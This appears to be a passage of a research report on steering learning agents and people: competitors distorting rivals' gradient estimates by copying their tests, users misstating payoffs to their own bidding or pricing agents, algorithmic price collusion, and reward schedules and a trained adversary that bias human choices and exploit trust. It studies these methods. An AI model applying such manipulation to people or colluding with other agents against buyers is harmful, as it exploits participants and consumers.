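A competitor usually cannot alter the profit figures a firm sees, but it may be able to distort what the firm infers from them. A firm that doesn't know its demand curve has to experiment by changing its output or price a little and watching its profit. If a competitor makes the same changes at the same time, the firm mistakes the competitor's effect on its profit for the effect of its own changes. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) calls the competitor the deceiver and the firm the victim. In this report's terms, they are the principal and the learner.

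### Learning from small tests

Frihauf, Krstic and Basar (2012), in *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games*, introduced a learning rule for players that can measure only their own payoffs. In the version that Tang and colleagues use, player $i$ has a current plan $u_i$ and adds a small oscillation to it:

$$x_i=u_i+a\sin(\omega_it),\qquad \frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{2k}{a}\,\pi_i(x)\sin(\omega_it).$$

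Here $a$ is the size of the tests, $k$ is the speed of learning and $\pi_i$ is the player's payoff. If the payoff tends to be higher when the oscillation is up, the plan rises. Each player uses a different frequency $\omega_i$, so the effects of the other players' tests cancel out over time. On average, each plan therefore moves up the gradient of its player's own payoff.

Suppose player 2 knows player 1's frequency and copies player 1's test, scaled by $c$:

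$$x_2=u_2+a\bigl[\sin(\omega_2t)+c\sin(\omega_1t)\bigr].$$

Player 1's payoff now responds to both movements at the frequency $\omega_1$. For small tests, its plan follows

$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=k\left(\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_1}+c\,\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_2}\right)$$

on average. The first term is the victim's own gradient, and the second is $c$ times the effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's payoff. The deceiver still estimates its own gradient correctly, because it uses only its own frequency to do so.

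### A duopoly

Two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is $12-x_1-x_2$. If both learn honestly, each produces 4 units and earns 16. The table shows the victim's profit when it tests outputs slightly below and above 4 units, with and without copying at $c=1$.

| | Victim tests 3.9 | Victim tests 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver stays at 4 | 15.99 | 15.99 |
| Deceiver copies the test | 16.38 | 15.58 |

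Without copying, the victim has no reason to move. With copying, lower output appears to pay, so the victim cuts back and the deceiver expands. They settle where

$$12-2x_1-x_2-c\,x_1=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 12-x_1-2x_2=0.$$

| | Victim's output | Deceiver's output | Price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Deceiver as Stackelberg leader | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
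| Copying with $c=0.5$ | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| Copying with $c=1$ | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 23.04 |

A Stackelberg leader has to produce 6 to get the follower down to 3, and its extra output lowers the price to 3. With $c=0.5$, the deceiver gets the victim down to 3 while producing only 4.5. It can produce less because it changes the victim's response, while the leader has to work with the follower's true best response. With $c=1$, the price falls by 2 whenever the victim tests one more unit, so the victim acts as if its output had twice its real effect on the price.

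The victim's true best response to 4.8 is 3.6, which would earn it 12.96. Its regret is therefore 1.44 per round while the copying lasts, so the theorems that cap a leader at the Stackelberg value against certain no-regret learners do not apply to it. No-regret guarantees assume that an opponent can't foresee the learner's choice in the current round. A deceiver that knows the test signal can foresee it, much like the opponent in Hartline's proof that no deterministic rule is safe.

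A player can also deceive some learners without inside information. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study learners that respond only to how often an opponent has played each action in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. They define the "deception bonus" as how much more the best deceptive strategy earns than the best fixed mixed strategy. They prove that even approximating the best deceptive payoff to within a constant factor is NP-hard against one standard learner of this kind. The deceiver in the duopoly has a simpler problem because it only chooses $c$.

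### Stability and profit targets

A deceptive Nash equilibrium is a stable resting point of the distorted learning process. At this point, the deceiver's own gradient is zero, and so is the sum of the victim's gradient and the added term. The point is stable in the sense that the players return to it exponentially fast after a small disturbance. In the duopoly, it is stable for any $c$ above −1.5.

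The point is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which the victim has an extra production cost of $c\,x_1^2/2$. Tang and colleagues compare this cost to a toll, except that no money changes hands and the victim acts as if it had to pay for harm the deceiver does to it.

The deceiver doesn't need to know the demand curve to choose $c$. It can set a profit target and raise $c$ slowly while its profit is below the target. In the duopoly, its profit rises with $c$ from 16 towards 36, the monopoly profit, so it can reach a target of 30. With a target of 40, it would keep raising $c$ forever. In other games a higher $c$ can reduce the deceiver's profit, so it has to know which way to adjust $c$.

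Tang and colleagues prove that the plans and $c$ converge to a small region around the deceptive equilibrium and its matching $c$ if the target is attainable and play starts close enough. Convergence also requires that the tests be small and fast and that $c$ change much more slowly than the plans.

The main example is a duopoly in which firms set prices. Each unit costs 30 to produce, and buyers purchase 100 units in total at any price but prefer the victim's product. When the victim tests a higher price, the deceiver copies the increase, so the victim loses fewer customers than it otherwise would.

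| | Victim's price | Deceiver's price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| $c=0.5$ | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $c=0.79$ | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

For any $c$ between 0 and 0.75, both firms earn more than under honest play. Tang and colleagues call this "benevolent deception", though the extra profit comes from the buyers. The deceiver can attain any profit as $c$ approaches 1.5, but only because buyers in this model never stop buying. The region of starting points from which play converges also shrinks as the target profit rises.

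### More firms and random tests

*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the price model to any number of firms, which can learn at different speeds and use tests of different sizes. A single deceiver with $c$ between −1 and 1 never makes the averaged learning process unstable. At $c=0.5$, the victim judges the effect of its own price as if the deceiver's product were half as desirable as it is. A firm with a more desirable product can therefore distort its rival's estimate more.

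Firms could make their tests harder to copy by choosing them at random, because a deceiver can reproduce a regular oscillation just by knowing its frequency. In *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025), the same three researchers show that deception still works if the deceiver can measure the victim's random signal in real time. The probability of convergence then approaches 1 as the random signals fluctuate faster. They also give an explicit range of $c$ that guarantees stability. For the quantity duopoly, it runs from −1 to 1, which is narrower than the full stable range.

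### Partial information is enough

Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, show that the deceiver doesn't need an exact copy of the signal. Their players act in rounds and see only their own payoffs. In each round, a player moves a distance $r$ from its plan in a random direction, then shifts the plan along that direction by an amount that depends on the payoff. Before acting, the deceiver receives a noisy copy of the victim's direction and adds $cr$ times this copy to its own move.

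When each action is a single number, the victim's average estimate of its gradient becomes, apart from a small error that honest learners also make,

$$\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_1}+c\,g\,\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_2},$$

where $g$ measures how closely the signal follows the victim's test on average. Noise unrelated to the test averages out. A deceiver that sees the test in only half the rounds has $g=0.5$ and can make up for this by doubling $c$, if it has room for the larger movements.

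The theorem guarantees convergence when

$$|c\,g|\,L<\gamma.$$

Here $L$ bounds how quickly the deceiver's effect on the victim changes as the players move, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly honest learning pulls them towards equilibrium. Both are 1 in the quantity duopoly, so with a perfect signal the guarantee covers any $c$ below 1. At $c=0.9$ the deceiver earns 22.56. After $n$ rounds, the mean squared distance from the deceptive equilibrium is at most of order

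$$\frac{1}{r^2n}+r^2.$$

With the best choice of $r$, halving this error takes about four times as many rounds, the same rate as for honest learning. So the victim can't rely on slow convergence as a warning, although a larger $c$ worsens the constants.

In a simulation, two players divided their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and used $c=0.8$. The victim cut its demand from 0.67 and 2 units to about 0.48 and 1.44. This lowered the deceiver's long-run cost by about 1.15 and raised the victim's by about 0.8.

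### When copying has no effect

If the deceiver's action has no marginal effect on the victim's payoff at the honest equilibrium, the added term is zero there and the equilibrium does not move. For example, suppose the deceiver and the victim each control a heater in the same room, and the victim cares only about keeping the room at 20 degrees. At that temperature, a slight change in either heater makes almost no difference to the victim, so the deceiver does not change where the temperature settles by copying the victim's tests. Tang and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a general condition of this kind for games with quadratic payoffs.

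A payment that depends only on the other player's action does not change honest behaviour, but it can make the victim immune by changing how the deceiver's action affects the victim's profit. If an outsider paid the victim 4 for every unit the deceiver produced, the deceiver's marginal effect on the victim's profit would be $4-x_1$, which is zero at the honest output of 4. Both firms would then keep producing 4 units for any stable $c$. The outsider would have to know the honest equilibrium to set this payment, and the 2026 paper calls immunity that depends on the equilibrium an unreliable defence.

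A more dependable defence is to break the link between the two players' tests within a round. The victim can draw a new test after the leak, or secretly reverse the direction of its test with probability one half. Delaying the deceiver's information by one round also works. In the 2026 simulations, each defence brought the players back near the honest equilibrium. However, a new draw or a reversal helps only if the deceiver can't observe the final action before moving.

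Even when copying shifts the equilibrium, the deceiver gains only if the victim's action affects the deceiver's payoff. When each action is a single number and the equilibrium is not at the edge of the allowed range, the conditions in the 2026 paper imply that some small positive or negative $c$ helps the deceiver if each player's action affects the other's payoff at the equilibrium.

### When both firms copy

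If both firms in the quantity duopoly copy each other with $c=1$, each produces 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Their combined profit is 36, the same as a monopolist's. Each firm sets its output as if the other would always match its changes, so together they restrict output as a cartel would.

But neither firm has a reason to stop at $c=1$. If one firm raises its $c$ to 2 while the other stays at 1, the first earns 21.4 and the other earns 14.3. If both go to 2, each earns 17.28, and if both go to 5, each earns 13.5, which is less than under honest play.

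In Tang and colleagues' 2024 paper, both firms in the price duopoly adjust $c$ towards profit targets. When the targets were 1,200 for the firm that buyers prefer and 1,800 for the other, both firms reached them, at prices of about 70 and 56. Mutual deception requires stable prices, and because each firm's changes to $c$ also affect the other's profit, the joint adjustment of the two values of $c$ must be stable too.

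### How a competitor could get the signal

Competitors often find it hard to observe a firm's output while the firm is still experimenting. A regular oscillation in a public price would be easier to copy, and the timing need not be perfect. If the deceiver's copy is 60 degrees out of phase, the distortion is half as strong as it would be with perfect timing. It disappears at 90 degrees and reverses beyond that. A small error in the frequency would make the copy drift in and out of phase, so the deceiver has to keep it synchronised.

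Online sellers can get much the same result by matching prices, without knowing anything about a rival's algorithm. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated a seller that used a bandit algorithm to choose among 91 prices and ignored its competitor. When the competitor matched the seller's price in real time, both ended up charging close to the monopoly price of 0.80, compared with a competitive price of 0.40, however noisy the profit data were.

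In the simulation, each seller's demand fell by 0.9 for each unit increase in its own price and rose by 0.6 for each unit increase in the other's. Hansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that when a competitor always changes its price by the same amount, the seller sees demand fall by only 0.3 per unit, so raising the price looks much safer than it is. A deceiver with $c=1$ creates the same distortion.

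Prices could rise without the sellers matching them on purpose. When two sellers independently used the same kind of algorithm and their profit data contained little noise, their experiments became correlated and prices rose to about the monopoly level. Prices stayed competitive when the data were noisy or the algorithms chose their experiments at random.

These results make accidental or price-matching versions of the effect more plausible than the version Tang and colleagues support with proofs and simulations, in which a competitor secretly copies its rival's tests. The effect depends on a victim that ignores its competitor's actions. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that considered competitors' prices. A victim that recorded the deceiver's price alongside its own could separate the two prices' effects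 on its profit, because the deceiver's price also varies with the deceiver's own tests. If the competitor matched every price exactly, the victim could not tell from its records which price had changed its profit.

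## Users who misstate their goals to their own software agents

A firm can influence a rival's learning software by giving false information to its own software, without seeing or copying the rival's tests. Advertisers, for example, often enter what a click is worth to them, and a program then bids for them in a long series of auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether users of such programs do best by entering the truth.

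In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, each user gives a software agent some of the numbers that determine the user's payoffs, such as a production cost. The agents then play a game against each other for many rounds, and each minimises its regret according to the numbers it received. The agents only adapt, but the users choose the numbers strategically. Since these numbers affect how all the agents end up playing, the users are playing a second game when they choose them, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. Each user is a principal who wants to steer the other user's learning agent.

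### How a false payoff moves the other agent

The main example is a game in which the two sides want opposite things. The first number in each cell is the row user's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The agents never settle on one cell, because one of them always gains by switching. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with each agent's probabilities making the other agent's two actions equally good. The row agent plays Top 2/3 of the time, which gives the column agent an expected payoff of 1/3 from either Left or Right. The column agent plays Left 2/5 of the time, which gives the row agent an expected payoff of 1/5 from either Top or Bottom.

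How often the column agent plays Left therefore depends on the row agent's payoffs. Suppose the row user enters 1 instead of 2 for the top-left cell. Top looks worse to the row agent, so it plays Bottom more often. The column agent responds by playing Left more often, since Left has a payoff of 3 against Bottom. That makes Top attractive again, and on average the column agent ends up playing Left half the time. The row agent still plays Top 2/3 of the time on average, because the column agent's payoffs determine that frequency.

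The row user's true payoff rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The column user can do the same by misstating the 3 in the bottom-left cell:

| Row user enters (truth 2) | Column user enters (truth 3) | Share of Top | Share of Left | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/5, 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 2/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/5, 1/3 |

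The misinformed row agent in the second line plays badly when judged by the true payoffs. Its regret is 1/6, because always playing Top against the same opponent moves would have earned 1/2 per round. But an agent that knew the true payoffs would play Top more often, and the column agent would move back towards Right in response.

If the column user is honest, a bigger lie benefits the row user even more, up to a point. By entering −0.9, the row user gets about 0.94 per round. Entering −1.1 makes Bottom look better whatever the column agent does, so the row agent always plays it. The column agent then always plays Left, and the row user gets −1.

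### When both users misstate their payoffs

If $p$ is the share of Top and $q$ the share of Left, the true payoffs are

$$u_{\text{row}}=\tfrac15+5\bigl(p-\tfrac25\bigr)\bigl(q-\tfrac25\bigr),\qquad u_{\text{col}}=\tfrac13-6\bigl(p-\tfrac23\bigr)\bigl(q-\tfrac13\bigr).$$

The row user's entry determines $q$ and the column user's entry determines $p$. The row user has a reason to change $q$ unless $p$ is 2/5, and the column user has a reason to change $p$ unless $q$ is 1/3. Entries of 3 and 1/3 produce these shares, so they are the equilibrium of the users' game. Both products are then zero, as they are when both users are honest, and the users earn the same as they would by being honest.

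Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds in every two-by-two "opposing-interests" game, where each player does better on a different diagonal of the payoff table. Honesty is an equilibrium only if the honest mixes stay the same when the players swap places, as in ordinary matching pennies.

The equilibrium is a weak prediction of what users would do. At the equilibrium, the row user gets 1/5 from any entry above −1, so they have no reason to choose 3 over the others. Both users would also earn more if each entered 1, although each could then gain by changing their own entry.

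### When one user has a dominant action

A user can gain by misstating payoffs even if one action is better for them whatever the other side does. In a version of another example by Kolumbus and Nisan, Bottom is always better for the row user:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

When both users state their payoffs truthfully, their agents settle on Bottom and Left, and each user gets 2. If the row user tells their agent that Top is always better, the column agent learns to play Right and the row user gets 3. The row user does better still by greatly exaggerating the payoff of Top against Left. The row agent then plays Top half the time, the column agent almost always plays Right, and the row user's payoff approaches 3.5, the Stackelberg value. The row user achieves this without announcing or committing to anything.

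The column user can then respond by entering almost 4 for the top-left cell. The row agent has to play Top nearly always to keep the column agent indifferent, and the payoffs approach 3 and 4. Both users are better off than if both had been honest.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action gains by lying to their agent if the Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome of honest reporting and the agent accepts a wide enough range of numbers.

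### When two firms compete on quantity

Lying can also leave both users worse off. Take the quantity duopoly from the previous section, where the price is 12 minus total output, but let each unit cost 6 to produce. Each firm tells its agent a production cost, and the agents choose the outputs. In these units, Kolumbus and Nisan's example gives:

| | Costs entered | Outputs | Price | True profits |
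|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 8 | 4, 4 |
| First firm understates | 4.5, 6 | 3, 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5, 2.25 |
| Users' equilibrium | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4, 2.4 | 7.2 | 2.88, 2.88 |

An agent told that its firm's costs are lower than they are produces more, and the rival's agent responds by producing less. If only one firm understates its costs, it earns exactly what a Stackelberg leader would. The rival's agent correctly identifies what is best for it, unlike a firm whose tests a competitor copies.

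In two-firm games of this kind, the price in the users' equilibrium is never higher than under honest play. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were honest. But a firm with much lower costs than its rival can gain by driving the rival out. For example, if the firms' true costs are 5 and 8, they earn about 11.1 and 0.1 when both are honest. If the first firm tells its agent that its cost is 4, the agent produces 4 units, the price falls to 8, and the second firm stops producing. The first firm then earns 12.

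Honesty is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing when both are honest, or if both have zero costs. The zero-cost exception arises because the model does not let a firm enter a negative cost.

### What the results assume

These payoffs are long-run averages, and they depend on the average play of any no-regret agents converging to a known equilibrium. Average play converges in the two-by-two games above because each has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. For the quantity game, Kolumbus and Nisan rely on an earlier theorem about average play. Even when average play converges, the agents' behaviour can keep cycling. In a simulation of the opposing-interests game with honest entries, multiplicative-weights agents kept changing their mixes for all 50,000 rounds, yet played Top 66.5% of the time and Left 40.5%, close to the predicted 66.7% and 40%.

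If a game has several coarse correlated equilibria, some no-regret agents will produce averages that swing between two of them forever. The users' payoffs then depend on which algorithms the agents use, so a theorem about all no-regret agents cannot establish which entries are best.

### Auctions between learning agents

Users can have reason to misstate their goals to software agents that bid for them in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people do better to bid less than the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) finds that this reverses when certain kinds of learning agent bid for their users. Users then do best to tell their agents the item's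 true value in a first-price auction, but can gain by misstating it in a second-price auction.

Suppose two multiplicative-weights agents, with values of 1 and 0.5, bid in a long series of second-price auctions. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. From then on, the second agent earns nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning to favor 0.5 over lower bids. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and the first agent pays only about 0.27 on average.

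A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 would lose every auction by telling the agent the true value. If the user enters 1 instead, the agent wins nearly all of them at an average price of about 0.27, gaining the user about 0.13 each time. The users' game has many equilibria, in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other enters any of a range of lower values. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore could not predict how much the seller would earn.

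In a first-price auction, the winning agent keeps trying to lower its bid. Whenever that bid falls far enough below the losing agent's value, the losing agent earns something, so it keeps learning. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents converge at all, the one with the higher value wins and pays about the lower value. The result is then the same as in a second-price auction with honest bids, so neither user gains by lying to their agent.

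The proof needs both conditions. Two other no-regret agents could, for example, always bid the same amount as each other, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 a quarter of the time each. If the item is worth 1 to each agent, the average price is then 0.46. Honesty also stops being best when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other. If two users both value a click at 1, one enters as high a value as possible and the other enters about 0.54. The seller's share of the total value falls to 11%, from 31% when both users are honest. These figures are based on a formula that fits the simulations but that Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved.

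In the second-price auction, the result depends on how much the losing agent can learn before it starts losing every time. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, prove that the losing agent learns to bid its value only if it learns faster than the winner. Otherwise, it keeps bidding below its value. They also show that a seller can correct this underbidding by adding a little randomness, so that a low bidder sometimes wins and its agent keeps getting useful feedback. If the users' values change from round to round, the competition varies enough to provide that feedback without added randomness.

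The type of agent matters too. Aggarwal and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, agents colluded in first-price auctions and bid their values in second-price auctions. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) considers an agent that bids whatever value the user enters. With this agent, users do best by entering their true value in a second-price auction, but doing so in a first-price auction gains them nothing because they pay the item's full value if they win.

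Dube proves that a user's gain from lying equals the difference between the user's payoff when the agent is told the truth and the highest payoff the user could get from the agent's behaviour. This calculation holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, so it misses the gain in the opposing-interests game, where no lie would help the row user if the column agent kept playing Left 2/5 of the time.

Users can also let their agents pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos show that this leads to collusion in first-price auctions, whereas lying to mean-based agents does not. If two users value the item at 1 and 0.5, the first does best to have their agent pay the other agent 0.25 whenever that agent bids zero. The users' average payoffs rise from 0.5 and 0 to about 0.56 and 0.25, and the seller loses more than half its revenue.

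### If users can revise what they entered

In all these models, users choose their numbers or payment rules once and keep them while the agents learn. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos mention that users could themselves learn which payment rules to use, but do not study this.

If users revised their entries only after the agents had settled, they would be playing the users' game repeatedly. In the duopoly with costs of 6, if both firms keep entering the best reply to the other's last entry, their entries go 6, 4.5, 4.875, 4.78 and approach the equilibrium of 4.8, where both earn less than at the start. In the opposing-interests game, if users made small revisions in the profitable direction, their entries would circle the equilibrium.

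Firms that looked further ahead could do better. If both entered a cost of 7.5, each agent would produce 1.5 units and each firm would earn 4.5, half the monopoly profit. Either firm could gain by entering a lower cost, but the other could respond at its next revision. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) studies sellers that can occasionally replace their pricing algorithms, and concludes that collusion is inevitable. But those algorithms are fixed rules that react to the rival's price, so the result does not cover agents that learn.

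Users would have much more control if they could revise the payoffs they enter while the agents are still learning. A user could make any action look best to their own agent, and so choose its moves almost directly. In a game by Deng and colleagues, a leader averages 0.99 by playing Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. To reproduce this, the user would first enter payoffs that slightly favour Top, then halfway through enter payoffs that favour Bottom by 100 times as much. A multiplicative-weights agent would switch to Bottom within about 1% of the remaining rounds, while the other agent was still acting on what it learned in the first half.

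## Reward schedules designed to bias people's choices

A principal can also steer people without paying them extra or misreporting anything. In two experimental programmes, the principal steered participants mostly by deciding when rewards appeared. In their shared main task, the rules fixed the total number of rewards in advance, and every reward a participant found was real.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the first programme, the Choice Engineering Competition, in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Each participant makes 100 choices between two options. On each trial, a reward may be assigned to one option, both or neither, and participants learn only whether the option they chose had one. The schedule's designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option and tries to get participants to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. Some designers wrote a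 fixed schedule in advance, while others submitted an adaptive program that assigned each reward based on the participant's choices so far.

In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the most successful entry. They report that the organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one schedule. Participants received 40 cents plus 1 cent for every reward they found.

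Because the rewards are split equally, a no-regret guarantee offers no protection here. Always choosing the target earns 25 rewards, as does always choosing the other option. A participant who collects at least 25 therefore has no regret, whatever share of their choices went to the target.

### Schedules built from models of learning

An obvious plan is to put the target's rewards in the first 25 trials and the other option's rewards in the last 25. This would work well on some of the algorithms in earlier sections. For example, a multiplicative-weights learner with a step size of 1 that saw both options' rewards would choose the target about 99% of the time, because the target gains a lead of 25 rewards early and stays ahead until the final trial.

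A learner that forgets is harder to steer this way. In Q-learning, which researchers often use as a model of human learning, the learner keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome. If the estimate moves a tenth of the way each time, ten unrewarded choices of an option reduce its estimate by about two thirds. In simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, the obvious plan got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55% of the time.

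There are about $6\times10^{46}$ possible fixed schedules, so a designer with a model of the learner can search for a better one. Dan and Loewenstein did this with Q-learning and with a rival model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), which combines several behavioural tendencies. They then tried all the schedules on the simulated Q-learner:

| Schedule | Target choices, fixed | Target choices, adaptive |
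|---|---|---|
| Obvious plan | 55% | not tested |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

A schedule optimised for the wrong model did slightly worse than the obvious plan.

With people, CATIE was the better model. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a summary of the organisers' results, reports that the CATIE-based schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. It calls this schedule the most effective, but that can only be true among fixed schedules, because an adaptive entry based on a psychological hunch beat every other entry in the competition.

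Even among fixed schedules, models may have only a small advantage over intuition. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers of that adaptive entry recalls that their best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, drew about 64% of choices to the target, which was not significantly different from the result of the fixed-track winner. The competition therefore gives weaker evidence that models beat intuition than that CATIE predicts people's choices more accurately than Q-learning does.

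### A pattern that keeps people on one side

The adaptive entry is called RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers got the idea while testing their fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people might stay with an option because they could predict its rewards, even if those rewards were no better.

RaCaS therefore rewards choices of the target at regular intervals, which first lengthen and then shorten:

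| Trials | Which choices of the target pay |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second |
| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

The pattern stops if the participant chooses the other option and resumes only once they return to the target. After ten unrewarded choices of the target in a row, an easier version begins, so that people who have lost track of the pattern can find it again.

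The program also has to place 25 rewards behind the other option, and it puts many of them where participants are unlikely to look. A participant who has noticed that every fourth choice of the target is rewarded will almost certainly choose the target on the fourth trial, so RaCaS can put a reward behind the other option on that trial without the participant ever knowing. It puts any remaining rewards in the last few trials, when many participants have stopped checking the other option.

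The organisers tested two nearly identical versions of RaCaS on a total of 262 people, who chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. The versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, about five percentage points above the best fixed schedule. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a Cohen's $d$ of 1.16, meaning the average was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split. This implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so participants varied a lot.

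That is a very large effect compared with those of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that are meant to influence decisions. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. But many nudges have to change decisions that people already have reasons to make one way or the other, while the two options in the competition differed only in their rewards.

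It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from regularity. Because RaCaS hid rewards on the other side, participants' choices of the target were rewarded more often. They chose it 70% of the time and found about 75% of their rewards there. Someone who ignored patterns and compared only the average reward from each side would also have favored the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle, in which people who rarely try the other option keep underestimating it. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of ambiguity, and propose testing schedules that vary in regularity.

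### What the bias cost participants

People assigned to RaCaS found about 25.4 rewards on average, roughly what they would have found by choosing at random, so as a group they had no regret. Under the other schedules, participants who divided their choices fairly evenly found 30.6 rewards on average and the rest found 28.6, so being assigned to RaCaS still cost a person between 3 and 5 cents.

Among the people assigned to RaCaS, those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Some of this difference may reflect luck, because a participant who happened to find the late rewards on the non-target side would have earned more and also kept choosing that side, which reduced the bias.

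### Training an adversary on a model of people

The designers of RaCaS started from a hunch about people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for weaknesses. Their method has three steps:

1. Record how people behave in an ordinary version of a task, and train a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. Such a network has an internal memory that it updates after every trial.
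2. Train a second program, the adversary, to steer this network by reinforcement learning. In the two-option task, the adversary earns a reward whenever the network picks the target.
3. Let the trained adversary loose on new people. The network now only follows along, and its memory gives the adversary a running summary of what the person has learned.

The second step takes hundreds of thousands of training iterations, far too many to run with human participants, so it uses the network in their place. Similarly, LIO uses a simulated update in place of the recipient's real one.

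Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first was the competition's task, with the same limit of 25 rewards per option.

| Task | People whose data trained the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 in a random order |
| Trust game, adversary maximises its earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a trustee that repaid at random |
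| Trust game, adversary equalises earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap than with random repayments |

In the two-option task, the adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person had settled on it, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally and saved the remaining rewards for later. It used up the other option's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that option. If the person switched away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

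In one simulation, the network tended to return to the target option immediately after trying the other option and getting no reward. The adversary learned to assign a reward to the other option on the next trial, when the network had just switched away from it.

The adversary drew 76.4% of choices to the target when it played against the network, about six percentage points more than with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push the network into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where its predictions may be poor.

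The researchers also trained an adversary against simulated Q-learners. It led a Q-learner to choose the target option 73.4% of the time, but the figure fell to 58.1% with the network trained on people's choices. The adversary trained on people's choices reached only 55.2% against a network that imitated Q-learners. These results agree with the competition's finding that a schedule designed for Q-learning is a poor fit for people.

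The human-trained adversary did about as well as RaCaS (70% compared with 69.8%), although nobody had designed it around regular patterns. Both programs hid the other option's rewards when the participant was committed to the target, and this may explain much of RaCaS's success. However, the two programs were tested on different groups of people, and the adversary's opening run of rewards is also a simple pattern.

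### Mistakes and misplaced trust

In the go/no-go task, participants pressed the space bar when a common "go" shape appeared and held back when a rare "no-go" shape appeared. The adversary gave no rewards. It could only choose the order of the 350 trials, one in ten of which was a no-go trial, and it had no access to the participant's responses.

The adversary placed more of the no-go trials late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It couldn't put them all at the end, because participants would then have had to stay alert for only a short time. Its order caused about two extra errors per person, a statistically significant increase, but most responses were still correct.

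The trust game has ten rounds. In each round, the participant receives 20 units, worth 1 cent each, and can invest any part of them with a trustee. The investment triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. For example, if the participant invests 10 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, each player ends the round with 20.

An adversary whose objective was to earn as much as possible played the trustee. It began with generous repayments, which encouraged larger investments, then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a participant invested very little in the early rounds, the adversary repaid up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. This strategy resembles a free-fall contract, in which the principal also pays first and benefits later.

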